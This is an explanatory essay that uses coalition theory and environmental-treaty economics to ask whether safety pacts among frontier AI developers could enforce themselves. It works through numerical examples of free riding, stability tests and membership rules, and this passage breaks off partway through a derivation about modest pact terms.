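# Can AI developers' safety pacts enforce themselves? Coalition theory with spillovers

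## What is a developer safety pact, and why must it enforce itself?

A developer safety pact is an agreement among frontier AI developers to do joint safety work, slow the growth of their systems' capabilities, or both. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to the National Law Review, California's SB 53 defines them as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year.

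A pact can commit its signatories, the developers inside it, to joint safety research, pacing or both. In joint safety research, they put staff, money and computing power into problems that all of them face, and anyone who reads the results can copy them. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability progress, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. A developer that paces itself lowers a risk that everyone shares, since a serious accident with one company's model could hurt its rivals and, even more, the public. But only the developer that slows down releases its products later, loses customers and perhaps loses its lead.

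Developers have made several joint commitments since 2023, but it is less clear whether a demanding pact could last. Economists who study environmental treaties have found that when cooperation also benefits those who stay out, the coalitions that hold without an outside enforcer tend to be small.

### Spillovers and free riding

A spillover, or externality, is an effect of one party's action on others who neither pay for it nor are paid for it. Factory smoke is a harmful spillover. Beneficial spillovers are a problem too, because people supply too little of a thing when most of the benefit goes to others. The extreme case is a public good, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* defines by two properties: one person's use leaves no less for others, and nobody can keep others from using it.

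The encyclopedia's example is a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he can't stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by it. Suppose the light is worth $100 to each of them and costs $150 (the encyclopedia uses these figures for a radio station). If they split the bill, each comes out $25 ahead. If Bob pays for all of it, he loses $50 and Sally gains $100. Bob therefore does best by not paying, whether or not Sally is willing to pay. The same is true for Sally, so the street stays dark, although both would rather have split the bill.

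To free ride is to enjoy such a good while leaving others to provide it. The temptation to free ride can prevent the good from being produced at all, and then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* observes, there is nothing to ride on. The absence of free riders in an industry is therefore no evidence that it has no free rider problem.

Suppose a frontier developer spends a year on a method for catching models that behave well only while someone is testing them, and then publishes it. Its rivals can use the method the next day without taking anything away from the developer. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), argue that markets may supply too little AI safety because a company carries the costs of such work but cannot capture all the benefits, and each company may hold back in the hope of relying on the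 others' work. If the developer kept its method secret, the method would no longer be a public good, but rivals could not use it to test their models, and a failure in one of those models might harm everyone.

Pacing has the same structure, except that developers contribute by holding back instead of spending. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can contribute to a public good by giving up resources or by constraining themselves, as when they limit pollution.

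### Why no one can count on a court

Bob and Sally can solve their problem by signing a contract that a court will enforce, as companies often do. But in many countries, cartel agreements between firms are not legal, as Barrett (1995) notes in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the FAO (the UN's food and agriculture agency). A pacing pact is, on its face, an agreement among competitors to bring out better products more slowly. Competition law might permit some versions of it, but a developer would be unwise to sign one assuming that a judge will enforce it.

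Enforcement is even harder across borders. No third party can enforce an agreement between states. An injured state can go to the International Court of Justice, but, as Barrett points out, nobody can make the accused state defend itself there or accept the punishment. Developers are not states, but a pact between American and Chinese developers would still need a court whose rulings bind both, and it is unclear which court that would be.

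A court must also be able to recognise a breach. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, concede that it may be unclear whether a company is living up to an agreement to develop AI responsibly. This applies even to joint research, where the case against relying on courts is otherwise weaker. A court could probably enforce a promise to pay a fixed sum into a common laboratory, as it would any other contract, but it could hardly order a company to send its best researchers rather than its spare ones.

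Even a perfect court would solve only part of the problem, because contract law binds developers who sign a pact but doesn't make anyone sign. Similarly, Hoel (1992) points out in *International Environment Conventions* that unless international law forces countries into an agreement, each can stay outside, enjoy almost the same benefits and bear none of the costs. A government could force developers to take part, but that would be regulation rather than a self-enforcing pact.

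A pact has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because it gains by doing so, with no court or government to compel it. If one party breaks its word, the others can only change their own behaviour, by sharing less, slowing down less or ending the arrangement. Each party must therefore do at least as well by staying in as it would by leaving, given what the others would then do. This is stricter than requiring that everyone be better off with the pact than with no pact at all. Splitting the bill for a streetlight meets that weaker condition, but the light doesn't get built if each neighbour does better by leaving the others to pay.

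### The base model

Checking that condition takes numbers, and a very simple model supplies them. Each of n developers picks a level of effort. Every unit of effort, whoever makes it, is worth 1 to every developer. The developer that makes the effort also pays for it, and the cost climbs steeply: it is half the square of the effort, so that doubling the effort quadruples the cost. A developer whose own effort is q therefore gets

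(sum of all efforts) − q²/2.

Barrett used this model for countries controlling pollution. Here, its two adjustable weights, one on benefits and one on costs, are both set to 1. The results are illustrations, not estimates for real companies, and the five developers below are hypothetical.

Suppose five developers each act alone. A developer's first unit of effort brings it 1 and costs it ½, so it makes that effort. A second unit would bring another 1 but cost another 1½, so it stops. (In calculus terms, the marginal benefit is always 1 and the marginal cost at effort q is q, so the two are equal at q = 1.) The other developers' efforts raise its payoff but don't change what its own effort brings, so they don't affect its choice. With all five at effort 1, the total effort is 5 and each developer gets 5 − ½ = 4.5.

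If the five developers act together, they choose the effort levels that give the group the most. Each unit of effort now counts for 5, because all five benefit from it. A developer's fifth unit is worth making because it costs 4½, but a sixth would cost 5½ and isn't. So each developer chooses 5 units, the total is 25, and each gets 25 − 12.5 = 12.5, nearly three times what it got alone.

The same reasoning applies to pacts that only some developers join. In a pact with k signatories, each chooses k because it counts the benefit to all k signatories and to nobody else. Outsiders, the developers that have not joined, still choose 1.

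| Five developers | Effort of each | Total effort | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pact | 1 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Pact of three | signatories 3, outsiders 1 | 11 | signatories 6.5, outsiders 10.5 |
| Full pact (all five) | 5 | 25 | 12.5 |

In the middle row everyone gains from the pact, and the two developers that stayed out gain the most. Signatories to the full pact also have a reason to cut their effort. If one dropped to effort 1 while the other four stayed at 5, the total would fall only to 21. The one that cut its effort would get 20.5 instead of 12.5, and the other four would get 8.5 each. A court could forbid this, but without one, whether the pact holds depends on how the other four would respond.

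The meaning of "effort" depends on the pact. In joint research, it is the staff, money and computing time a developer puts into safety work, and the sum of efforts is the body of results everyone can use. In pacing, it is the capability progress a developer gives up, say in months of delay, and the sum is the reduction in the risk they all face. The rising cost seems reasonable in both cases. A short delay may cost little more than some extra testing, whereas a long one loses customers to rivals.

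The model treats the developers as identical and adds up their research efforts as if no two teams ever did the same work. Its outsiders always choose 1, whereas a real outsider might speed up when its rivals slow down. It also counts only the developers' payoffs. If the public also gains from safer AI, then 5 each is best for the five companies but too little for everyone else.

### Where the theory comes from

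The question of which coalitions hold together came from the study of cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) examines an industry where some firms hold back output to keep the price up, while the rest sell as much as they like at that price. The firms outside the cartel earn more than its members. The paper quotes George Stigler's remark that the promoter of a merger can expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation." Yet a cartel can survive, because a member that leaves pushes the price down and may lose more from that than it gains from selling freely. The paper calls a cartel stable when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In its worked example, the only stable cartel has three firms, however many more the industry contains.

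Economists then applied this test to environmental treaties, as Carraro and Siniscalco (1997) recount in their survey, *International Environmental Agreements*. Building on earlier work by Barrett, Hoel gave an example with 100 countries in which only two cooperate, and those two cut their emissions from 0.99 to 0.98 of the level they would choose if they ignored the environment. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, found that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded from two models that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource. None of this work was about AI, and there may be too few frontier developers to compare to Barrett's "many countries".

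### The 2019 argument about AI companies

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, argued in 2019 that AI developers face a problem of this kind. They could still write then that there was little regulation aimed at AI. Their paper is best read now as history, though its reasoning does not depend on the technology of that year.

They argued that the ordinary reasons for a company to make safe products, which are customers, liability law and regulation, are weaker in AI. Buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is, regulators can't easily judge it either, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought anything. Competition makes matters worse. If being first is worth a lot, a company has a reason to cut safety work to get ahead, and its rivals then have a reason to do the same. All of them may end up in roughly the places they would have held anyway, but with more dangerous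 products. *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI's summary of the paper, said that companies may prefer to compete on safe systems but believe they can't, because someone else might get to market first.

The argument depends on a real advantage in coming first, which the paper noted might not exist, since latecomers can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. Drug companies also care about speed but don't race to the bottom in this way. According to the paper, the most likely reason is that regulation and liability already make them pay for unsafe products. The paper used "cooperation" to mean keeping up an acceptable level of safety work while competing on everything else, so it was not proposing a general slowdown.

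To find out what would help, the paper used a game with two companies. Let p be the probability that the other company cooperates. A company's payoff is a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects on a partner that cooperates, and d if both defect. It should cooperate when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

Cooperation therefore becomes more likely with more trust (a higher p), a larger reward for mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting the other side, and a worse outcome when nobody cooperates. The practical proposals that followed were mostly mild ones, such as correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals, collaborating on research, opening development to more oversight and rewarding companies that meet high standards.

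Trust comes first on that list, but it can do less than its place suggests. In the base model, effort 1 is a developer's best choice whatever the others do. In the paper's terms, c is larger than a and d is larger than b, so no value of p satisfies the inequality, even if the developer is certain that the other side will cooperate. Trust helps a company that would cooperate if it were sure of the others, but a company that would rather free ride on reliable partners will cooperate only if its payoffs change. The paper notes that repeated dealings can change them, since a company that expects retaliation later has less to gain from defecting now, and that its one-shot game is probably too pessimistic. But that game has only two companies, so it cannot show a third developer benefiting from a pact that the other two keep.

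## How is a coalition valued when its actions affect outsiders?

A group of developers is harder to value once a third developer is in the game. Any test of whether a pact will hold has to start with that value, because whether members would benefit from leaving depends on what they would get on their own.

Game theorists usually record a coalition's value in a characteristic function, which gives every coalition one number, called its worth. A coalition's worth is the most its members can secure together without outside help. Three players, A, B and C, can form seven coalitions (three singles, three pairs and the full set), so seven numbers describe the whole game. This works well if, for example, the players are traders who gain only from the goods they swap, because what A and B can gain by trading with each other doesn't depend on what C does.

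In the base model, a coalition can't be given a single value, because its payoff depends on whether the outsiders form a pact. Suppose A stays on its own, as a coalition of one, and makes effort 1. If B and C also act alone, they each make effort 1 and A gets 2.5. If B and C have a pact, they each make effort 2 and A gets 4.5, although A has done nothing differently.

Theorists used to avoid this problem by assuming that outsiders would do whatever hurt the coalition most. For a public good, that means contributing nothing, which Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, say may be a "very unreasonable forecast". In the base model, the assumption would put A's worth at only 0.5, but B and C would each have to give up effort that makes them better off, purely to spite A. The assumption also makes agreements look more stable than they are. If leavers expect the worst possible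 treatment, hardly anyone will leave, and Chander (2003), in *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation*, notes that in some games every efficient outcome may then count as stable.

### The partition function

*N‐person games in partition function form* (Thrall and Lucas, 1963) replaces the single number for each coalition with a partition function, which gives a coalition a worth in each partition that contains it. A partition sorts all the players into groups, with each player in exactly one group. A is worth 2.5 when B and C are apart and 4.5 when they are together. If no coalition's worth ever changes with the grouping of the others, the partition function reduces to a characteristic function.

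The price is a longer list. Three players can be grouped in five ways, four in 15 and five in 52. Thrall and Lucas themselves gave results only for games of up to three players. The base model is much easier to handle because its developers are identical, so only the sizes of the groups matter. A group of size s, whose members each make effort s, produces s² in all, so each member gets

(sum of the squares of all the group sizes) − s²/2.

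Ray and Vohra used this same model, with the same numbers, for regions that control pollution. For three developers it gives the following.

| Three developers | Total effort | Payoff of each | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pact | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Pact of two | 5 | signatories 3, outsider 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Full pact | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

When B and C join forces, A gains 2. Economists say that a game has positive externalities when a merger of two groups raises the worth of the others, and negative externalities when it lowers their worth, regardless of what the merger does for its own members. Currarini (2002), in *Stable Organizations with Externalities*, gives public goods as an example of positive externalities and trade areas as an example of negative ones, since countries outside a trade area lose business to those inside.

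A safety pact could help or harm outsiders. Outsiders gain if the signatories publish their research, but they may be at a disadvantage against better-equipped rivals if the signatories share computing power or useful results only among themselves. The base model covers only the case where outsiders gain.

### The core, and what a leaver expects

The core is the set of ways to divide what a full pact yields so that no group of members, whether one developer or several, could do better by leaving. This is a demanding test of whether the pact can hold. If no division passes, the core is empty, and some developers will have a reason to leave, whatever the terms.

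Applying the test requires knowing what the leavers would get, and with spillovers that depends on how the remaining members regroup. In *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities* (working paper 1994, final version 1997), Chander and Tulkens called this long-standing question "a major unsolved problem". They proposed that the leavers should expect everyone else to break up and act alone. Each outsider would then do what is best for itself, so the assumption doesn't require anyone to act out of spite. Game theorists call this the gamma assumption. Under the opposite assumption, delta, the leavers expect everyone else to stay together as one group.

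An example with just four developers shows how much the choice matters. In a full pact, each developer makes effort 4 and gets 16 − 8 = 8. The table shows what each leaver would get instead.

| Leaving a full pact of four | If the rest break up (gamma) | If the rest stay together (delta) |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| Two developers, as a pair | 4 | 6 |
| Three developers, as a trio | 5.5 | 5.5 |

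If the rest break up, any group that leaves averages less than 8 per member. An equal split of the full pact's 32 gives each of the four members 8, so it is in the core. If the rest stay together, a lone leaver gets 9.5. Each member would then need at least 9.5 to stay, or 38 in all, so no division of the 32 is enough and the core is empty.

The same is true of larger groups. In a full pact of n, each developer gets n²/2. A developer that leaves alone gets n − ½ if the others break up (the gamma assumption), which is always less than it gets by staying. If the others stay together (the delta assumption), it gets (n − 1)² + ½, which is more than it gets by staying whenever n is above 3. When n is 3, it gets 4.5 either way, as in the earlier table. So in the base model, gamma supports a full pact of any size, while delta supports one of at most three developers.

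With positive externalities, a leaver who expects a break-up is being as pessimistic as it reasonably can be. With negative externalities, expecting a break-up is optimistic. For example, a country that quits a trade area would much rather see the area fall apart than face it intact. Chander (2015) proves in *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games* that with positive externalities, any division that survives the delta test also survives the gamma test, and that the converse holds with negative externalities.

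### Would the others really break up?

Environmental economists have disagreed since the 1990s about what the remaining signatories do when one leaves a pact. Barrett, Carraro and Siniscalco use a stability test borrowed from the study of cartels, which assumes that the others stay together and generally predicts small pacts. Chander and Tulkens assume that the others break up, and predict a pact that every country joins. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026), a recent review of the field, attributes the small coalitions entirely to the stability test and the full ones to the assumption that any departure destroys the agreement. If that is right, someone must defend the assumption behind either prediction before it can count as a finding about countries.

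Barrett objects that the break-up isn't a credible threat. The base model supports this, at least in the short run. After one of four developers leaves, the other three get 5.5 each if they keep their pact and 3.5 each if they dissolve it, so each would lose 2 by dissolving it.

Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, reply that the other side "legitimates free riding". They argue that it is rational for the remaining members to tolerate a departure only if the leaver is unimportant. If the leaver matters a great deal, the remaining members do better to threaten a break-up, since the threat should keep it from leaving. This explains why the members would want to be able to make the threat, but not why they would carry it out.

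Chander's 2003 paper tries to fill that gap. He considers three players who repeatedly try to form a pact. In each round, every player announces whether it will join. If all three agree, the full pact forms. If any player refuses, the others don't form a smaller pact. All three act alone for that round, then try again. In his example, each player gets 1/3 in the full pact and nothing without a pact, while each member of a two-player pact gets 1/8. If one player refuses, the other two could form a pact and take 1/8 each. But if they expect to get 1/3 in the next round and don't discount the future too heavily, they do better to act alone for a round and wait for the full pact.

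In the base model with four developers, if one leaves and the other three break up, each of the three loses 2 per round until the leaver returns and gains 2.5 per round afterwards. If they value a payoff in the next round at 90% of the same payoff now, breaking up leaves them better off only if the leaver returns within seven rounds.

The argument therefore depends on how long the leaver would hold out. The leaver has a reason to do so, because although it gets only 3.5 while everyone is apart, it gets 9.5 from then on if the other three lose patience and form their own pact. Chander recognises that the players might end up in a war of attrition and that his game has other equilibria. He argues that they would settle on the full pact because each can work out that it is the best outcome for all of them together. He sets aside the outcomes in which one player free rides, arguing that players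 who choose independently couldn't coordinate on who it should be. That last step seems to me the weakest, since real parties talk beforehand and often know which of them is the reluctant one.

Renegotiation makes waiting even harder. Miller and Watson (2025), in *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, study a coalition that tries to influence outsiders with promises and threats but can reopen its own agreement. If it renegotiates in every period, it can't commit to a punishment that lasts beyond the next meeting, because its members would drop it there. The coalition's membership is fixed in their model, so the model doesn't cover a break-up directly. But three developers that have just dissolved their pact to make a point are in a similar position, since they can meet again the next week and recover 2 each.

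Ray and Vohra reject both assumptions and have each group forecast what the remaining players would actually do. With four developers, the other three would stay together if one left, so one commits to staying out and gets 9.5. With five, if one stayed out, the other four would split into one and three, as in the four-developer case. The first outsider would then get 10.5, less than the 12.5 it would get in the full pact. By the same reasoning, the full pact forms with two, three, five or eight developers, but not with four, six or seven. The exact numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously, but they do show that neither assumption is right for every group size. Ray and Vohra also assume that signed agreements are binding and can't take in new members, but without a court, developers can't count on a safety pact being binding.

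### The sign of the externality and the rules of membership

What happens after a departure also depends on the rules for joining. In *Stable coalition structures with externalities*, Yi (1997) compared three sets of rules. Under open membership, anyone may join a coalition without asking. Under coalition unanimity, a coalition forms only if all its proposed members agree. Under equilibrium binding agreements, coalitions can split into smaller ones but can't merge. According to Currarini, Yi's work showed that the sign of the externality is a useful guide to which coalitions form. Eyckmans and Finus (2009) summarise the wider literature as finding that positive externalities encourage free riding and lead to small stable coalitions, while negative ones encourage cooperation and lead to large ones.

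The base model shows why consent can matter. Suppose someone proposes a pact among all four developers that any one of them can cancel by refusing. A developer that refuses gets 3.5, provided the other three don't then sign a pact of their own. If the rule instead lets the other three go ahead, the refuser gets 9.5. A unanimity rule can therefore make the gamma assumption a term of the agreement, so developers don't have to guess what the others would do after a refusal.

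*Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games* (Finus and Rundshagen, 2009) compares six sets of rules and finds that agreements tend to be easier to sustain when members can turn applicants away and when forming a coalition takes a higher degree of consensus. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* (Yi, 1998) studies firms whose research largely benefits their rivals too, a situation close to that of developers that publish safety work. It finds that exclusive membership leads to more concentrated coalitions and more research than open membership does, but that a coalition of all firms is rarely an equilibrium under either rule.

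### What should a developer expect?

If a pact is for joint research, a developer considering leaving should probably expect the others to stay together. They would still gain from working together, and they could hardly dissolve the pact to punish the leaver without hurting themselves. The case for waiting also depends on developers being patient, which they may not be in an industry where a few months' lead can matter. A developer publicly known to be reluctant can also announce that it will stay out and let the others decide whether to go on without it.

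Climate treaties support the same conclusion. After the United States refused to join the Kyoto Protocol, Chander asked whether the remaining countries would implement or abandon it. They brought it into force in 2005. Grabisch and colleagues mention that Canada later withdrew from Kyoto and the United States from the Paris Agreement, and the other members did not disband in either case. This is modest evidence, since a treaty that requires little of its members is easy to stay in.

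A break-up is more believable when the pact is about pacing. In the base model, a developer's cost depends only on its own effort, but in reality slowing down costs more when a rival doesn't. If a large developer left a pacing pact, the others might abandon it because staying had become too costly, even if they had no wish to punish anyone. A developer that foresaw this would have less reason to leave. But the pact could break up in the same way if a developer left for an unrelated reason, such as a change of management, and the developers that had slowed down could not be sure that the leaver would ever come back.

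## Why do stable coalitions stay small when outsiders benefit?

Suppose, then, that a developer thinking of leaving a pact expects the others to stay in it. Each remaining signatory would choose its effort again, now considering the benefits to one fewer developer. Under this assumption, a pact passes the test that d'Aspremont and colleagues devised for cartels if it is internally stable, meaning no signatory would gain by leaving, and externally stable, meaning no outsider would gain by joining. Both conditions consider one developer moving at a time.

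### Where the number three comes from

In the base model, each of k signatories makes effort k, so together they produce k². The n − k outsiders add 1 each, which makes the total effort k² + n − k. A signatory pays k²/2 and an outsider pays ½, so their payoffs are:

signatory: n − k + k²/2

outsider: k² + n − k − ½

A signatory that leaves becomes an outsider to a pact of k − 1. Its new payoff is therefore the outsider's formula with k − 1 in place of k:

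(k − 1)² + n − (k − 1) − ½ = k² − 3k + n + 3/2.

It has no reason to leave if it already gets at least that much:

n − k + k²/2 ≥ k² − 3k + n + 3/2.

The n on each side cancels. Moving everything to one side and doubling it gives

k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0, which is the same as (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0.

This is true only when k is between 1 and 3. In a pact of four or more, every signatory would do better by leaving, however many developers the industry has.

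External stability follows from the same formula. An outsider that joins a pact of k becomes a member of a pact of k + 1, so it stays out if such a member would do at least as well by leaving. Replacing k with k + 1 gives k(k − 2) ≥ 0, which is true of any pact of two or more. At k = 2, a third developer does equally well whether it joins or not. Barrett's FAO report assumes that a country in this position joins, so the stable pact has three members whenever there are at least three countries.

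| Five developers | Signatory gets | Outsider gets | Signatory would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pact | – | 4.5 | – |
| Pact of two | 5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Pact of three | 6.5 | 10.5 | 6.5 |
| Pact of four | 9 | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| Full pact | 12.5 | – | 16.5 |

A member of the full five-member pact can raise its payoff from 12.5 to 16.5 by leaving. One of the remaining four can then raise its payoff from 9 to 10.5 by leaving too. Once only three remain, none of them gains by leaving.

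Raising the value of safety or lowering the cost of effort doesn't make the stable coalition larger. The FAO report puts adjustable weights on benefits and costs, but in this model the weights multiply every payoff by the same factor, so they don't change whether a member does better by staying or leaving.

### Why leaving pays

A developer that leaves a pact of k members cuts its effort from k to 1, which saves it (k² − 1)/2. It loses the benefit of the k − 1 units it no longer produces. It also loses one unit from each of the k − 1 remaining members, who now choose their effort to benefit one fewer developer. The total loss is 2(k − 1).

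With three signatories, a member that leaves saves 4 and loses 4. With four, it saves 7.5 and loses 6, and with five, it saves 12 and loses 8. The saving grows faster than the loss because a larger pact demands more effort from each member, and each extra unit of effort is harder to provide than the one before.

The only punishment for leaving here is that the remaining signatories cut their effort. If the other four members of a full pact had kept their effort at 5, the leaver would have got 20.5 instead of 16.5. According to the FAO report, this punishment is credible because cutting effort is now best for the signatories as a group.

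A limit of three members matters much less when there are few developers. With five developers, a pact of three achieves 45% of the gain that a full pact would bring. With ten developers, it achieves 12%, and with a hundred, about 0.1%.

The number three depends on the payoff formula. The FAO report lists other formulas, including one that always gives a pact of two. In another, each unit of effort costs the same but brings less benefit as total effort rises, and no pact forms.

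The test also doesn't show which developers would join. Five developers can form ten different trios, and each developer would rather be one of the two left out. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, compares the decision to join to the game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. The FAO report suggests that differences between countries could determine who joins, because those with the most to gain would join first.

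### When signatories move first

In the base model, outsiders make effort 1 whatever the signatories do. In his one-shot 1994 model, Barrett made the benefit of each further unit of effort shrink as total effort grows, so outsiders do less when signatories do more. He also let the signatories move first, knowing how the outsiders would respond, which would gain them nothing in the base model. The stable pact could then include anywhere from two players to all of them, depending on the costs and benefits, but it was large only when there was little to gain from cooperating.

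Osmani and Tol (2006), in *The case of two self-enforcing international agreements for environmental protection*, work through examples of this model with ten countries. When cutting pollution is cheap relative to its benefits, the stable pact has five members. But countries acting alone already make 87% of the cuts that they would make together, and full cooperation would raise their combined payoff by only 1.7%. The pact of five achieves about a fifth of that. When cuts are expensive relative to their benefits, full cooperation would more than double the combined payoff, from 430 to 893. The stable pact then has two members and brings the total to only 465. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2022), in *Stable IEAs when countries choose emission and abatement separately*, note that this pattern has become known as the "paradox of cooperation". (An IEA is an international environmental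 agreement.)

Barrett's larger pacts had a technical flaw because they could require countries to cut more pollution than they produced. In Osmani and Tol's first example, if pollution does harm from the first unit, each country has 10 units to cut, but each member of a pact of six would cut 10.9. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, solved the model algebraically and considered only cases where emissions stay positive. They found that with more than four countries, exactly one pact size is stable, and it is always two, three or four.

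They also found that signatories are nearly as badly off as they can be when the pact is stable. This happens because signatories move first. A very small group of signatories can do little and rely on outsiders to make up the difference. As the group grows, fewer outsiders are left to rely on, and members' payoffs fall until the pact is big enough for the gains from cooperation to make up for the loss. In Osmani and Tol's first example, the payoff per member is lowest in a pact of four and nearly as low in the stable pact of five.

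Rubio and Ulph (2006), in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited*, objected to limiting the costs and benefits in this way. They allowed the full range but didn't let emissions fall below zero. This restored Barrett's main results, including stable pacts of any size. The two sides therefore disagree about whether large stable pacts exist, but neither found one that achieves much when there is a lot to gain.

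The assumption that signatories move first is doubtful. Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, asks how they could commit to moving first, and why identical countries should gain this advantage by signing and lose it by leaving. The assumption is even harder to justify for AI developers, because the company furthest ahead may refuse to sign.

### Broad or deep

Barrett's 1997 paper shows the trade-off in a simpler model. Each developer either cooperates or doesn't. In the plainest version, a developer that cooperates gives up c and provides b to every developer, itself included. Since c is larger than b, nobody cooperates alone. If k signatories decide together, each one's cooperation brings the group k·b, so they cooperate only if k·b is more than c.

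The stable size is therefore the smallest whole number above c/b (or c/b itself, if it is a whole number and members go ahead when they exactly break even). A smaller pact would do nothing, and if the pact had one more member, a member could leave and the rest would carry on.

The table shows what happens with five developers when b is 1.

| Cost of cooperating | Stable pact | Combined payoff with that pact | Combined payoff if all five cooperate |
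|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | two | 7 | 17.5 |
| 2.5 | three | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 3.5 | four | 6 | 7.5 |
| 4.5 | all five | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the bottom row, each developer gives up 4.5 and receives 5. If one left, the other four would each have to give up 4.5 to receive 4, so they would stop, and the leaver would get nothing. Chander and Tulkens assumed this break-up, and here it is credible because the remaining members are better off stopping. In the top row, a full pact would be worth seven times as much, but it wouldn't last, because the others would continue if one left.

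In one of Barrett's examples, 150 countries can all cooperate, and each gives up 149 to receive 150. He concludes that self-enforcing treaties work worst when cooperation is needed most. A column on the economics site VoxEU describes the agreements he predicts as "broad but shallow, or deep but narrow".

The gains from cooperating can be small even when the problem is large. Barrett argues that this was the case for the ozone layer, because a ban on the chemicals that damage it was so valuable that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. If frontier developers had equally strong reasons to do a certain kind of safety work, they could probably all agree to do it, but the agreement would add little. A pact matters more for work that no developer would do alone, but the model predicts that few developers would join such a pact.

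### Unequal developers

All of these models assume that the players are identical, which frontier developers are not. Differences between developers may not make pacts larger, even though a developer with a lot to lose from an accident has more reason to join. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis studied a similar case with two types of country, one more sensitive to pollution than the other. The stable pacts were still very small, and if the difference was large enough, they contained only one type. In some cases, making the countries unequal broke up a pact that had been stable when they were identical.

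Unequal countries can form larger pacts, but these may achieve little. Grabisch and colleagues describe a model by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which large stable coalitions form only if they include countries that gain a lot from polluting and suffer relatively little from pollution. These countries contribute little, so the larger membership hardly reduces emissions.

Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, reports results from STACO, a climate model that divides the world into 12 unequal regions. Over a century, full cooperation would be worth about $6.0 trillion, compared with $2.0 trillion if every region acted alone. Under the standard rules, with no payments between members, no coalition was stable. An efficient agreement would assign most emission cuts to regions such as China, where they are cheap in the model, while much of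 the benefit would go to regions such as Europe. The regions making the cuts would then leave. A safety pact could have the same problem if it relied on one developer's research staff while its rivals had more to gain from the results.

### Rival pacts

The standard test also allows only one pact at a time, so developers outside it must act alone. In the base model, this restriction understates what pacts can achieve. If three of five developers form a pact, they get 6.5 each and the other two get 10.5 each. If the other two then form their own pact, they get 11 each and the first three get 8.5 each. No developer would gain by leaving its pact or switching to the other one. Two rival pacts, perhaps one American and one Chinese, would achieve 62.5% of the gain available from a full pact, compared with 45% for the three-developer pact alone.

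Osmani and Tol found a similar effect in Barrett's 1994 model. With ten countries and expensive emission cuts, the single stable pact has two members. If a second pact is allowed, one pact has three members and the other has two, and the combined payoff rises by 26%. The improvement is about 15% with 20 countries and about 1% with 100, because two small pacts still leave almost everyone outside. When cuts are cheap, a second pact can slightly lower the combined payoff.

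Results in STACO also improve when several pacts are possible. If a region can join only with every member's consent, the best single stable coalition raises the world's payoff from $1.96 trillion to $2.19 trillion. The best set of three separate coalitions raises it to $2.45 trillion, but this achieves only 12% of the possible gain.

The case for developers forming separate pacts depends on whether each pact's work benefits the other. This benefit is plausible if both pacts publish their safety research, but less plausible if each exists mainly to help its members beat the other pact's members.

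### Deciding more than once

In the standard test, each developer decides once and ignores what others might do next. Ray and Vohra's forecasts showed that this simplification matters for a pact of five, because a developer that foresees that another would leave after it is better off staying.

Foresight doesn't always favour cooperation, though. Finus reviews models in which countries decide in turn, and finds that early movers have a reason to commit to doing little, which pressures the rest to do more. He also describes work by Rubio and Ulph in which countries can repeatedly reconsider their membership as pollution builds up. Over an unlimited future, the number of members never rises. It did rise in an earlier two-period version, mainly because the model ended after the second period, so there was less damage left to prevent and countries gave up little by joining.

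Repeated dealings also let members punish a developer that signs and then cheats, but cheating is a separate problem from staying out. Barrett's repeated-game model includes such punishments, and its predictions for large groups are just as pessimistic.

### Can modest terms buy more members?

The easiest assumption to relax seems to be that signatories always choose what is best for them jointly. In the base model, this means each member of a full pact contributes effort 5, but members could agree to do less. In *Modesty May Pay!*, Finus and Maus (2008) argue that modest targets can attract enough extra members to make an agreement more successful overall, although it still falls short of the best outcome.

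Finus's 2004 paper, which predates that work, shows how this happens. Signatories count only a fraction of the benefit they bring one another. One of his two examples is mathematically the same as the base model, so the numbers carry over. If the fraction is 0.65, each signatory in a pact with k members makes an effort of 0.65k.

With five developers, each now makes effort 3.25 and gets 10.97. If one leaves, the other four cut their effort to 2.6 each and the leaver gets 10.9. The gain from staying is tiny, but it is enough to keep all five in the pact. Everyone also does better than in the ambitious pact of three, where signatories get 6.5 and outsiders 10.5. The modest pact achieves about four-fifths of the possible gain, compared with less than half for the ambitious one.

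The terms have to stay modest, however many developers join. If each of k members makes effort x, and the others scale back in the same proportion when one leaves, then leaving doesn't pay as long as

x² − 4x + 2x/k + 1 ≤ 0.

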